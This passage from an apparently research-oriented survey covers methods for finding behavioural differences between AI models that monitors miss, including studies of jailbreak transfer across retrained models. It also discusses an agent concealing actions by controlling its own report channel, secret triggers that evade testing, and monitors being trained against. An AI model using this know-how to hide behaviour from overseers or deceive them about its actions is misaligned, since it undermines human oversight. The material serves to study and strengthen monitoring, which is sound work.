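3. Rank the unlabelled inputs by how much the heads disagree, and ask a person to label the top few.
4. Keep the head that gets the most of these right.

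The penalty targets dependence because classifiers can easily disagree without using different features. A classifier and its exact opposite disagree on every input, but both rely on the same feature.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on pictures of birds, after removing every training picture of a water bird on land or a land bird on water. They measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. An ordinary ensemble of two networks scored 34.8%, and using labels to choose the better network raised this only to 36.0%. Training two heads to disagree and then using labels to choose between them gave 82.4%, because one head had learned to classify by the bird rather than the background and the labels could be used to select it.

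The method also needed few labels. With four labelled examples from the new setting, it did better than two fine-tuning methods did with 128. It did less well on photographs of faces, where it reached 55.0% on the worst subgroup with or without subgroup labels for tuning. A rival reached 81.1% with those labels and 40.6% without them.

#### Applying the method to the sensor model

An evaluator can adapt this procedure to a finished model by treating the heads as rival hypotheses about it. The evaluator then runs the model on the selected inputs instead of having a person label them.

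Suppose the evaluator knows the deployed sensor model's formula except for the value of a, and knows that every coefficient is between −5 and 5. Two candidates fit the data with x2 = x3, and a reward for disagreeing on new inputs pushes them as far apart as the limits allow, to a = −2 and a = 5. Their outputs on three unlabelled inputs are:

| Input | Candidate with a = −2 | Candidate with a = 5 | Gap |
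|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 7, 7) | 31 | 31 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0) | −2 | 5 | 7 |
| (1, 2, 4) | 18 | 4 | 14 |

The evaluator therefore tests the deployed model on (1, 2, 4). Suppose the model returns 13. The candidate with a = −2 is closer, but it is still wrong on every input where the sensors disagree. Because the evaluator knows the formula, they can solve 14 − 2a = 13 to find the exact value, a = 0.5. With a large neural network, the evaluator has no such equation to solve and can only hope that one of the candidates is close.

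#### A version for language models

*Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) uses many heads on reward models, which are language models that score answers according to human preferences. People disagree about what makes a good answer, so several readings of the same preference data can be valid. A hundred heads add 0.03% to the size of a network with two billion parameters. The method, HyRe, tests every head on a few labelled examples from the target user, then weights each head in proportion to e^(−L), where L is its number of errors. Three heads that make 0, 1 and 3 errors would get weights of about 71%, 26% and 4%.

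With one to five examples per target, HyRe improved accuracy by 20% across 32 personalisation tasks. However, Lee, Williams and colleagues note that it can only reweight the preferences its heads already represent, so it cannot recover a target outside their range. On a test of preferences for harmless answers, it raised an ensemble's accuracy from 50.9% to 57.7%, while a model fine-tuned on such preferences reached 73.3%. They also note that HyRe was ineffective when the kind of input changed as well as the preferences.

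### Constructing inputs that divide models

If no existing input separates two models, an evaluator can build one that does. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, asked which neural networks recognise images most like people do. Nearly all the networks agreed on ordinary test images, so the researchers generated images on which two networks gave confident, incompatible answers.

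Suppose the goal is an image in which model A detects a 7 but not a 3, and model B detects a 3 but not a 7. The image's score is the smallest of four numbers: A's probability for 7, one minus A's probability for 3, B's probability for 3, and one minus B's probability for 7. If A gives 0.9 to the 7 and 0.1 to the 3, while B gives 0.8 to the 3 and 0.3 to the 7, the score is 0.7, just below the 0.75 that Golan and colleagues required. A computer starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise the score.

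Any answer a person then gives counts against at least one of the models, because it cannot match both. The evaluator does not need to know the correct answer while constructing the image. This is an advantage over ordinary adversarial examples, whose makers have to assume that their changes to an image leave its correct label unchanged.

Golan and colleagues showed thirty people 720 such images of digits and 100 ordinary ones. Many images that two conventional classifiers labelled differently looked meaningless to people, which was evidence against both classifiers. A network with a separate model of how each digit looks matched human judgements best, but no network matched them fully.

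In the sensor model, the same kind of search finds the missing direction by itself. The gap between two candidates is proportional to the gap between the sensor readings, so the search increases it fastest by raising one reading and lowering the other. Starting from the observed input (0, 2, 2), it might move to (0, 3, 1). The search needs no pool of unlabelled inputs, but the inputs it finds may never occur in use.

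#### Questions that divide language models

Researchers can look for disagreement between language models by giving them text that resembles real requests. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) started from a list of 3,307 values, such as task adherence and business optimisation, and had language models write requests that set two values against each other. In one request, a user about to present to a company's board wants a paragraph that promises, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs.

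Twelve models from four companies answered more than 300,000 such requests. Another model scored how strongly each answer favoured each of the two values, from 0 to 6. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each value and used the larger one as the measure of disagreement. At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000.

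Zhang and colleagues then tested whether disagreement helps locate problems. Three language models judged whether five OpenAI models had followed OpenAI's published rules for their behaviour. By majority vote, the judges found fault with all five on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and on 5.1% of requests where the OpenAI models strongly disagreed. Disagreement therefore helped show where to look, although any two judges agreed only about 70% of the time. The search can still miss shared failures, since the judges also found fault with all five on 0.7% of requests where the OpenAI models disagreed little.

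People can also choose the inputs, as D'Amour and colleagues did for their stress tests. A stress test needs no rival models, but someone must already suspect that the property it tests matters. An automatic search for disagreement between models can find problems that nobody suspected, if the models differ in the relevant way.

### Comparing two runs that differ in one detail

Some faults, such as an assistant's tendency to agree with whatever the user says, appear only when an evaluator compares two runs. If the runs differ in only one detail, a change in the output shows that the detail influenced the model.

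Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, use this design on seven reasoning models. In one set of tasks, a model makes an everyday choice, such as which flight to book. After checking that the choice is stable, the researchers repeat the task with an irrelevant remark against the chosen option, for instance that people have criticised the airline's labour practices. If the model switches, the remark probably caused the switch.

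Other tasks need different comparisons. When models rate essays or job applicants, scores vary from run to run, so Duzan and Cooper Stickland keep only remarks that shift the average by at least half a point on a ten-point scale and pass a strict significance test. For multiple-choice tests, they vary the position of the correct answers in the worked examples. The positions are random in one version and follow a pattern that points to a particular option in the other.

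Paired runs also let the researchers test another monitor, which reads the chain of thought. Once they know that a remark changed the model's choice, they can check whether this monitor detects the remark's influence. A later section gives the results.

In the sensor model, a paired run isolates the unknown coefficient. The output is 8 on (1, 2, 2) and 8 + a on (1, 3, 2), so the difference is a. This works even if the evaluator doesn't know the other coefficients, because the terms shared by both runs cancel. But in a large network, the effect of one detail may depend on the rest of the prompt, so one pair doesn't show how the model would respond to the same detail in other prompts.

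### Conditions for success

#### Some candidate must embody the difference

Searching for inputs on which the candidates disagree reveals nothing if they all make the same assumption. For example, no input separates sensor models that all end at a = 1.5. Similarly, Golan and colleagues note that two networks have no controversial image for a pair of digits if they both associate exactly the same images with each digit.

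In *Stable but Hidden*, Sevi and Laulainen (2026) found this problem in materials science. Chemists may have measured many compounds that contain element A or element B, but none that contains both. Any effect proportional to the amount of A times the amount of B is then zero throughout the data. If every fitted model leaves the effect out, the models can agree perfectly about compounds with both elements and all be wrong by the same amount. In tests on real materials, disagreement between models was a poor guide to which pairs of elements were hard to predict.

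Their remedy is to work out which effects the data leave open, without relying on differences between the models' predictions. For mixtures of six elements and formulas up to the third degree, there are six independent effects of this kind, each the product of the amounts of A and B multiplied by the amount of one of the six elements. Determining r unknown effects takes at least r measurements of compounds that contain both A and B. With noisy measurements, the smallest achievable squared error is roughly proportional to r/m, where m is the number of measurements.

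Sevi and Laulainen tested the approach on catalyst data, using 15 joint measurements for each of 60 pairs of elements. Corrections based on the six missing effects did better than corrections based on six generic ones for 98% of the pairs, and the median squared error was 25% lower. Two rules for choosing the measurements gave no detectable difference in the results, so having the right effects in the model mattered more than how the measurements were chosen.

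This is the most direct answer to the problem of shared assumptions, but it requires a list of possible effects. Chemists can write such a list for simple formulas in six quantities. Nobody has a comparable list for everything a language model might do, so evaluators have to rely on varied candidates and their own suspicions.

#### The probe must reach the relevant input

A useful candidate doesn't help unless its output differs from the others' on some test input. For example, training heads to disagree on unlabelled photographs fails if every cow in them also stands on grass.

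Some triggers are also too rare to find by searching. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains one particular string of twenty lower-case letters. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ such strings, so random testing would almost certainly miss the trigger. A step-by-step search does no better if the model's output stays exactly the same until the whole string is present. An evaluator might then have to read something other than the output, such as the model's activations.

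#### The model must not control the added channel

A channel counts as independent only if the model cannot shape what it shows. Suppose an agent writes a report of its work, while a separate system logs every file the agent opens. If the agent opens a customer file and denies it in the report, the log contradicts the report. But the log doesn't record emails, so if the agent emails out a file it had permission to open and denies that, the log won't show that the report is false.

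Mahran proves an exact limit on concealment. A model that controls one channel can use it to hide a difference between two situations only when every other channel gives the same reading for both. This limit holds only if the evaluator checks the channels against each other for contradictions, and if the other channels keep giving true readings whatever the model does with the one it controls.

A chain of thought and a final answer only partly meet this requirement, because the model writes both. Mahran points out that they come from the same computation, so altering the reasoning to hide something may also change the answer and reveal the concealment. Asking the model to explain itself further in the same text adds no independent channel, but a log that the model cannot write to does. A probe on activations also adds one, to the extent that the model cannot shape the activations the probe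 reads.

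## How far language models with equal scores differ in practice

So far, the evidence that equally good models behave differently has come mostly from image classifiers and small statistical models. Experiments on language models bear more directly on the dispute over whether trained models are alike, because researchers have trained the same language model several times and compared the results question by question. Other experiments change only the last part of the training data, or the number of bits used to store each trained weight.

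### Steady averages, unsteady answers

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied fifty training runs of the language model Pythia, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters (adjustable weights). The seed determined both the starting weights and the make-up of the training batches.

Accuracy on multiple-choice tests hardly depended on the seed. Only two of the fifty runs were outliers. Both were at the largest model size and had sudden jumps in training error. The paper concludes that language modelling is "largely stable".

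Individual answers were much less stable. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each run with the first run of its size using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical answers. On two science tests, kappa settled at about 0.5. If four options are equally popular, two models agree by chance 25% of the time, so a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer to about 62% of questions. Models this small are probably unsure of many answers, so they disagree easily. Scores on tests of gender bias also varied widely between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues conjecture that the tests are unreliable and that the runs don't really differ in bias.

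Copies that share their pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, agree much more. Zhou, Savova and Wang (*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, 2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older model suited to classifying text, with five random seeds on each of 13 tasks. The table shows four yes-or-no tasks on which accuracy varied little between seeds. The last column gives the lowest agreement possible given the error rates.

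| Task | Accuracy (standard deviation) | Same answer | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two questions mean the same? | 92.0% (0.07) | 96.0% | 84% |
| Does a sentence answer a question? | 94.5% (0.16) | 96.8% | 89% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 85.1% (0.24) | 94.8% | 70% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 84.0% (0.47) | 92.8% | 68% |

Changing the seed changed the answer on 3% to 7% of cases while moving the average score by less than half a point. That difference is real, but far smaller than it could have been. The paper opens with a diagram of two models that are each 60% accurate and agree on only 20% of cases, the lowest agreement possible for two such models on yes-or-no questions. The lowest average agreement measured was 67.6%, on a task where the copies didn't have equal scores, since their accuracy had a standard deviation of 13 points.

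### Which prompts break which model

For most monitors, disagreement between models about harmful requests matters more than disagreement about quiz answers. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply with a request it was safety-trained to refuse. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) asked in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* whether two models pretrained separately on the same data, then given the same safety training, would fail on the same jailbreaks.

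Chang and colleagues used a public collection of models with one billion parameters. The collection covers 25 data recipes, each a body of text with its own rules for filtering and mixing, and has three pretraining runs with different seeds for each recipe. They made two safety-trained versions of each model, changing only the order of the training examples, which produced 150 models. Each of these gave 20 responses to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, about 9.6 million in all, and another language model judged which responses were refusals. A model's failure rate on a prompt is the share of its coherent responses that were not refusals.

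Two models fail on the same prompts if their failure rates rise and fall together across the prompt set, which a correlation measures. But twenty responses give only a rough estimate of a failure rate, so even two identical models would correlate at less than 1. Chang and colleagues correct for this in three steps:

1. Split each model's responses to every prompt into odd-numbered and even-numbered ones, and compute the correlation *c* between the two sets of failure rates.
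2. Convert *c* into the reliability of all 20 responses, ρ = 2c/(1 + c).
3. Divide the raw correlation between models A and B by √(ρ_A·ρ_B).

If *c* is 0.82 for both models, for example, each has a reliability of 0.90, and a raw correlation of 0.73 becomes 0.81.

The table compares pairs that share a pretraining run, pairs that share only the data recipe, and pairs that share neither.

| | Same pretraining run | New seed, same data | New seed, new data |
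|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected correlation | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| Failure rate on the first model's worst tenth of prompts, relative to the first model's own | 99.4% | 93.1% | 91.9% |
| Prompts that break the first model at least nine times in ten and do the same to the second | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |

A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and new data lowered it by only another 0.032. The same order appeared in all 25 recipes. A new run also lowered the correlation in models with 150 million and 300 million parameters, and when Chang and colleagues replaced the safety data.

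The automatic judge is a weak point because it missed many refusals. Its labels gave an average failure rate of 52.8%, which an audit reduced to 27.8%. Two of the researchers therefore labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand. Before any noise correction, same-run pairs were 0.156 above new-seed pairs with the hand labels and 0.203 above with the judge's labels on the same responses. The effect is therefore present without the judge, though the judge may exaggerate it somewhat.

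#### Repeating a run with its own seed

Retraining the sensor model with the same seed gives the same model, but repeating a pretraining run at this scale does not. Chang and colleagues repeated one run twice from identical starting weights, with the data in the same order. The repeats correlated with the original and with each other at 0.844 on average, only slightly above the 0.814 for runs that used the same recipe with new seeds. Graphics processors don't always do arithmetic in the same order, and the resulting rounding differences evidently grow during training. Sharing only the starting weights or only the data order made no detectable difference.

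A developer who loses an audited model therefore can't get it back by rerunning the recipe with the recorded seed.

#### How often a model fails, and on what

Data had a much larger effect on how often a model failed. The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variation between models in average failure rate, the pretraining run within a recipe for 32%, and the order of the safety examples for 19%. These shares are uncertain, and the interval for the data recipe runs from 12% to 70%. Even for this average, comparing two recipes using one model from each is unreliable. Chang and colleagues found that such comparisons contradicted the average of all six models per recipe 23.4% of the time.

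The correlation does not measure differences in average failure rate. If one model failed half as often as another on every prompt, their failure rates would correlate perfectly. Chang and colleagues did not select models with equal average failure rates, so a monitor that reads only the average would distinguish some of their pairs.

### Two readings of a correlation of 0.81

These results give plenty of support to the view that training leaves mostly similar models. The square of the 0.811 correlation is about 0.66, so one model's failure rates account for roughly two-thirds of the variation in another's. Changing the data as well as the seed barely reduces this. On the prompts that break the first model most often, a model retrained with a new seed fails only about 7% less often. An audit of one run would give a fairly good idea of which prompts are dangerous for the next.

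Much of this agreement may arise because some requests are hard to refuse and some attacks work on nearly every model. Chang and colleagues checked this on 1,212 prompts, each combining one of 300 harmful requests with one of 91 attack templates. They estimated how strong each template and each request was for each model, and subtracted both effects. The difference in correlation between same-run and new-seed pairs then rose from 0.210 to 0.525. Because a correlation can't exceed 1, new-seed pairs can't have correlated at much more than 0.48 after this subtraction.

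The most damaging template also changes from run to run. The template that worked best on one model was also the best on a new-seed partner in only 27% of pairs, compared with 67% for models from the same pretraining run. The gap somewhat overstates the difference between runs, because each template's success rate averages only 5 to 24 prompts and the top templates often score close together. Rankings were more consistent when one template had a clear lead. When one template beat another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed 25.3% of the time on a new-seed partner and 2.2% of the time on a same-run partner. For leads above 20 points, it reversed 8.9% and 0.05% of the time, respectively.

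Both readings are right, but for different uses of an audit. Results from the previous run can help a developer a lot in roughly estimating how a new run will handle a large, mixed set of attacks. But if the developer built a defence around the single worst attack on one run, there is no good reason to expect that attack to be the worst on the next. Chang and colleagues recommend adversarial testing for each new pretraining run, and their figures support this.

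A monitor that records results for each prompt can easily detect differences between runs. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of the 75 pretraining runs as a reference, then tried to match the other model from each run to its reference by its pattern of failure rates. They matched all 75 correctly, and were still right 98% of the time with 50 randomly drawn prompts. For unseen runs, the same method identified the data recipe in only 24 of 50 attempts.

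An average over those 50 prompts would discard most of this information. By the counting argument, separating 75 runs takes at least seven yes-or-no readings, and 50 prompts with 20 responses each provide 1,000. But the method needs a reference model from the same run, and an evaluator who recognises a run cannot tell from that alone how it will behave on prompts outside the set.

### Models that separate only under further training

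The closest match on safety-relevant readings comes from Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They continued the pretraining of a partly trained billion-parameter model in six versions, which differed only in their last 500 million tokens, about 1% of the training so far. One version was trained on ordinary web text for those tokens, for instance, and another on harmful scenarios with critiques of unsafe answers. All six then received identical instruction training, which included examples of refusal.

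At that point the versions' average scores for refusing harmful requests, following instructions and general ability were within about one percentage point of each other, so a developer who looked only at these averages would have treated the versions as interchangeable. Lu and colleagues then trained them all further on the same examples of preferred and rejected answers, chosen mainly for helpfulness. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text version and by 24.0 in the safety-text version.

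The gap also appeared under reinforcement learning on a task unrelated to safety, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both versions learned the task about equally well, reaching 59.4% and 58.7% accuracy, but the refusal rate fell 16.9 points in the web-text version and 6.1 points in the safety-text version. Most of the protection disappeared when Lu and colleagues placed the safety text before a stretch of web text instead of after it.

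These versions may also have differed on individual prompts from the start, because Lu and colleagues matched them on averages. The difference they found is strictly outside the blind spot, because it appears only after further training. But deployed models are usually updated before long, and a monitor's reading from before an update may provide little information about the updated model.

The effect depends on how much training came before. When the same 500 million tokens were added after 504 billion tokens of training, the difference between the two versions fell from 9.1 points to 3.0, with a large spread between seeds. After four trillion, it was about 0.5. These results are good evidence that models with equal readings can still differ, but weak evidence that such a small change in data would matter in a fully trained model. The protected version also refused more harmless requests,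 so keeping more refusals was not purely a gain in safety.

### Compressed copies that keep their accuracy

Developers often compress a finished model by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, and release the compressed model if its benchmark accuracy has not dropped. Singh's compressed models showed that models with equal accuracy can answer different questions correctly. Other researchers have measured how many answers change and studied why the changes cancel out in the total score.

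*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared six quantization schemes on Llama 2 and Yi models. Accuracy stayed within two percentage points of the original model's, while up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. One 8-bit scheme changed almost none. The count excludes changes from one wrong answer to another. Including them would have raised it by 20% to 40% on multiple-choice tests.

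The gains and losses balance, even though a changed wrong answer may still be wrong, because compression changes wrong answers more often than right ones. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the model's margin, the difference in probability between its first and second choices. Compression acts like a small random disturbance that mostly changes answers with a small margin, and wrong answers tend to have smaller margins than right ones. For one 4-bit version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, 6.1% of right answers and 14.4% of wrong answers changed. In a test with 500 of each, about 31 right answers would become wrong and 72 wrong answers would change. If 40% of those 72 changed to the correct option, 29 would become right. Accuracy would then fall by 0.2 points, although 60 answers had changed between right and wrong.

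A stricter check is to count the questions that the original and the copy both answer correctly, which *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) calls correctness agreement. If both models have 80% accuracy, it can be anywhere from 60% to 80% of the questions.

Newer results show that mild compression changes few answers, but more than the change in average accuracy suggests. *Chinese Decision* (2026) compares 8-bit copies of three small models with the originals on 307,900 decisions. Accuracy changed by at most 0.018 percentage points, and the copies made the same first choice about 99% of the time. But between 948 and 1,240 decisions changed from right to wrong, and a similar number changed from wrong to right. On a smaller sample, running the largest model in different software at the same precision changed as many first choices as compression did.

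Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, studied 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Felicio compared the probabilities that each original and its copy gave to the next token at each position in a text. The share of positions where the most likely token changed was close to the average total variation distance between the two distributions, with a median ratio of 1.05. If that distance is 0.05, the copy's first choice differs at about 5% of positions. Both models read the same preceding text, so the measurement doesn't cover what happens when they write freely and one changed token can alter everything that follows.

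Neither number measures how much harm the changes do. Felicio describes two ways of removing weights from the same model that changed nearly the same share of tokens on mathematics problems, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8. Dutta and colleagues also found that copies with many changed answers did markedly worse in open-ended conversation, which the accuracy tests had missed, even though most of the changed multiple-choice answers were close calls to begin with.

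*One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) investigates whether disagreement between two compressed copies of a model can warn that an answer is wrong. If it can, the second copy would act as an additional probe, although it would share most of the original model's faults.

### Whether larger models agree more

Several results suggest that models become more alike as their size increases. Dutta and colleagues found that larger models usually changed fewer answers under compression. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, tracked next-token predictions through training. The predictions of models with different seeds first became more similar and then diverged. They converged again later in larger models, but never in the smallest. The models agreed more on common words than on rare ones, which is a problem for a monitor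 that looks for rare behaviour.

Internal measurements of the fifty Pythia runs support the same conclusion. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* compared each run's pattern of attention to earlier tokens with the average of the other nine runs of its size, and found agreement of 0.78 for the smallest models and about 0.94 for the largest. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, found that components that attend to the previous token appeared at about the same stage of training regardless of the seed, though not always in the same place in the network.

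The predictions of similar language models converge slowly as the models grow. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measured how far the predictions of similar models differ from their pooled prediction. In families of models with different seeds, and in pairs from successive releases, this disagreement fell in proportion to N^(−γ), where N is the number of parameters and γ is between about 0.08 and 0.20. Making a model ten times larger therefore reduces disagreement by only 17% to 37%. If the same law held from one billion to one trillion parameters, a quarter to a little over half of the disagreement would remain, but nobody has trained enough copies of such large models to check.

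Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also estimate that the error shared by all copies shrinks faster than their disagreement. If so, comparing separately trained copies would reveal a growing share of the mistakes that large models still make. The estimate depends on how much of the error no model could remove, which is hard to determine. Disagreement was higher on specialised material such as chess games and formal proofs than on ordinary text, so agreement on familiar inputs again overstates agreement elsewhere.

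Most of this variety disappears when models share their training history. In small models that process text one character at a time, sharing the first half of training removed about 63% of the disagreement between copies, according to the fitted curve. Copies lightly fine-tuned from a shared base disagreed even less. This agrees with the correlation of 0.984 between models from the same pretraining run. The loss of variety matters to developers who hope to find faults by comparing several models built on one base. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tried rewarding copies during training for disagreeing, as evaluators do when they search for diverse probes. The copies did disagree more, but mainly because each became worse at predicting text.

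### Missing evidence on large models and real monitors

Nearly all the experiments that repeat pretraining use models with at most a few billion parameters, mainly because larger runs take so much computing time. Chang and colleagues cite ten runs with seven billion parameters each that each took about 15,000 hours of processor time. They also trained their own models without the reinforcement learning that developers commonly apply after safety training. The compression studies include models with up to 72 billion parameters, but a compressed copy starts from the original's weights, so it differs from the original much less than a new run might.

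A second gap is that none of these experiments measured the blind spot of a deployed monitor, and using larger models would not be enough to close it. To measure the blind spot, researchers would take an actual probe or transcript reader, choose pairs of models whose readings have the same distribution, and compare the models' behaviour on other inputs. Van der Wal and colleagues compared models with similar accuracy, and Chang and colleagues compared models with the same training. Lu and colleagues came closest by matching refusal rates, but they matched only the averages and did not use a deployed monitor.

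Part of this work would take little effort, because Chang and colleagues have published their models' weights and the judge's labels for every prompt. Anyone could find pairs of runs with the same average refusal rate and measure how much they differ on individual prompts. This would show the blind spot of at least one very simple monitor, one that reads only the average refusal rate.

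## Whether internal readings separate models that outputs do not

Most comparisons of retrained language models use only the models' answers. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should also examine the models' internals, because two models can behave identically while one relies on sound reasoning and the other on a brittle shortcut.

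In the sensor model, every version returns 8 on the familiar input (1, 2, 2), but a probe on the intermediate product a·x2 reads 2a. The evaluator can work out a from this reading without trying an input on which the sensors disagree. A probe on 2·x1 reads 2 in every version, so it doesn't distinguish them. Internal readings can remove part of an output monitor's blind spot, but only if the probe reads the right quantity and the evaluator knows what that quantity implies for behaviour.

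### Two rules that fit the same brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested this on trained networks. They taught 270 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to accept or reject strings of brackets. The training data fit two rules:

- The *counting rule* accepts a string if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
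- The *nesting rule* also requires that, reading from left to right, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

Every string in the training data satisfied both rules, like `(())`, or neither, like `))`. The rules disagree about `())(`. The counting rule accepts it because it has two brackets of each kind, but the nesting rule rejects it because the first three brackets include two closing brackets and only one opening bracket.

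The models had one, two or three layers and differed in width, starting weights, data order and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). All reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. Li and colleagues then gave each model 1,000 new strings that the counting rule accepts and the nesting rule rejects.

When Li and colleagues grouped the models by their answers, one cluster formed around each rule. A third cluster contained 18 one-layer models that accepted a new string if it began with an opening bracket. These models can't have relied on that shortcut for familiar strings, because it would accept half of the unacceptable ones. The researchers suspect that the shortcut is left over from early training and that the models learned to suppress it only on familiar data.

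Many models followed neither rule exactly. Of the 270 models, 66 accepted every new string, 28 rejected at least 90% of them, and 176 fell in between. Depth and weight decay had the largest effects, and no one-layer model learned the nesting rule. Even with those settings fixed, changing only the starting weights or the data order could shift the share of rejected strings by more than 90 percentage points. A monitor that measures accuracy on familiar strings would miss these differences.

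### An attention pattern that predicts the rule

Each attention head in a transformer gives every earlier token a weight that determines how much information the head takes from that token. Li and colleagues examined these weights at the end of the string, where the model outputs its classification. At first they used only familiar strings.

Li and colleagues call a bracket a violation if closing brackets outnumber opening ones up to and including that bracket. In `))`, both brackets are violations. A head tracks violations in a string if it gives every violation more weight than any other bracket, or gives every violation less weight than any other bracket. They call it a *hierarchical head* if it does so on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other brackets.

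Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the new strings, but only 68% of the models that rejected more than half had such a head. Finding the head is therefore good evidence that a model leans towards the nesting rule, but not finding it is much weaker evidence of the opposite. In general, failing to find a feature with a probe doesn't prove that the feature is absent.

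Li and colleagues also made predictions for held-out models and scored the predictions by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two positive cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and two negative cases score 0.6 and 0.1. The positive case scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For a single yes-or-no reading, AUROC equals balanced accuracy.

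The table shows how well three kinds of information identified the models in the nesting cluster. In the last column, the held-back models had a combination of depth and weight decay that was not in the predictor's training data.

| Information used | AUROC, familiar settings | AUROC, new settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
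| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

A developer who had already trained many models with the same settings could do better by looking at the settings instead of the internals. The internal readings were more useful for unfamiliar settings, and they also helped among models with the same depth and weight decay. Wherever such models behaved differently from each other, the median model without a hierarchical head rejected no more new strings than the bottom quarter of those with one.

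#### Models that form questions

The second experiment is a cleaner test, because its 79 language models differed essentially only in their seeds. They learned to turn statements into yes-or-no questions. In the training sentences, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gave the same question as moving the main clause's auxiliary, and every model learned the task perfectly.

The two rules produce different questions from "My dog who doesn't sing does dance." Moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first one gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" In 59 models, Li and colleagues found at least one head that placed more than 20% of its attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of the familiar sentences.

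Of the models with such a head, 76% mostly moved the main auxiliary in new sentences, and these made up 85% of all the models that did so. That works out to about 45 of the 59 models with the head and about 8 of the 20 without it. The AUROC was 0.76. So an internal reading on familiar sentences separated models with the same recipe and the same perfect score, but it misclassified many of them.

In both experiments, the researchers knew which two rules to look for and had inputs that distinguished them. An evaluator in that position could simply run those inputs, as with (0, 1, 0) in the sensor model. Internal readings matter more when nobody can find such an input, as with a secret trigger, but then it is also much harder to learn which internal pattern goes with which behaviour.

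### When removing the pattern leaves the behaviour

One might expect a head that predicts the nesting rule to be part of how the model applies it. Li and colleagues checked by making every head spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens, which removes any violation-tracking pattern. The effect depended on the kind of hierarchical head:

- *Violation-detecting heads* always give violations more weight. Models with these heads on the new strings followed the nesting rule less after the change.
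- *Sign-matching heads* give violations more weight only if the last bracket is itself a violation, and otherwise give them less. Models with these heads on the new strings followed the nesting rule *more* after the change.

Sign-matching heads therefore predicted use of the nesting rule, even though they interfered with it. Li and colleagues suggest that the heads may be a by-product of learning the rule or may malfunction on new strings. Changing one head at a time gave the same pattern with smaller effects. In the question-forming models, removing the predictive heads changed use of the main-auxiliary rule by less than one percentage point on average.

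Removing a head may leave the behaviour in place because the model has another way to produce it. Earlier theoretical work had shown that a transformer can check nesting even with uniform attention. Tests on familiar data can also miss what a head does. Making the attention uniform lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and a model's drop in accuracy there correlated only weakly (0.24) with its change in accuracy on new strings.

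A by-product can be good enough for a monitor, which only needs to predict behaviour, not explain it. But the by-product may stop accompanying the behaviour when training changes, particularly if developers train the model against the monitor.

### Features that cause the answer

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, found that a model's internal causal mechanisms helped predict which of its answers would be right after a change in the input, such as a new language, a typing error or a rephrased question. They worked mainly with one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

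In one task, the model says whether an item's price lies between two amounts. A sensible algorithm checks whether the price is above the lower amount and whether it is below the upper one. Huang and colleagues located the parts of the activations that represent such steps, then used a method they call *counterfactual simulation*:

1. Run the model on the new question and record the part of its activations that represents one step.
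2. Copy that part into the model's activations while it processes a question it is known to answer correctly.
3. Check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.
4. Repeat with other known questions, and expect a right answer to the new question if the outputs usually follow the algorithm.

When the questions switched from dollars to another currency, the AUROC of counterfactual simulation fell only from 0.907 to 0.856. A probe on the last token of the prompt scored higher on familiar questions, at 0.955, but fell to 0.627 after the switch. The AUROC of the model's own confidence fell from 0.793 to 0.631. Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten such changes tested across five tasks.

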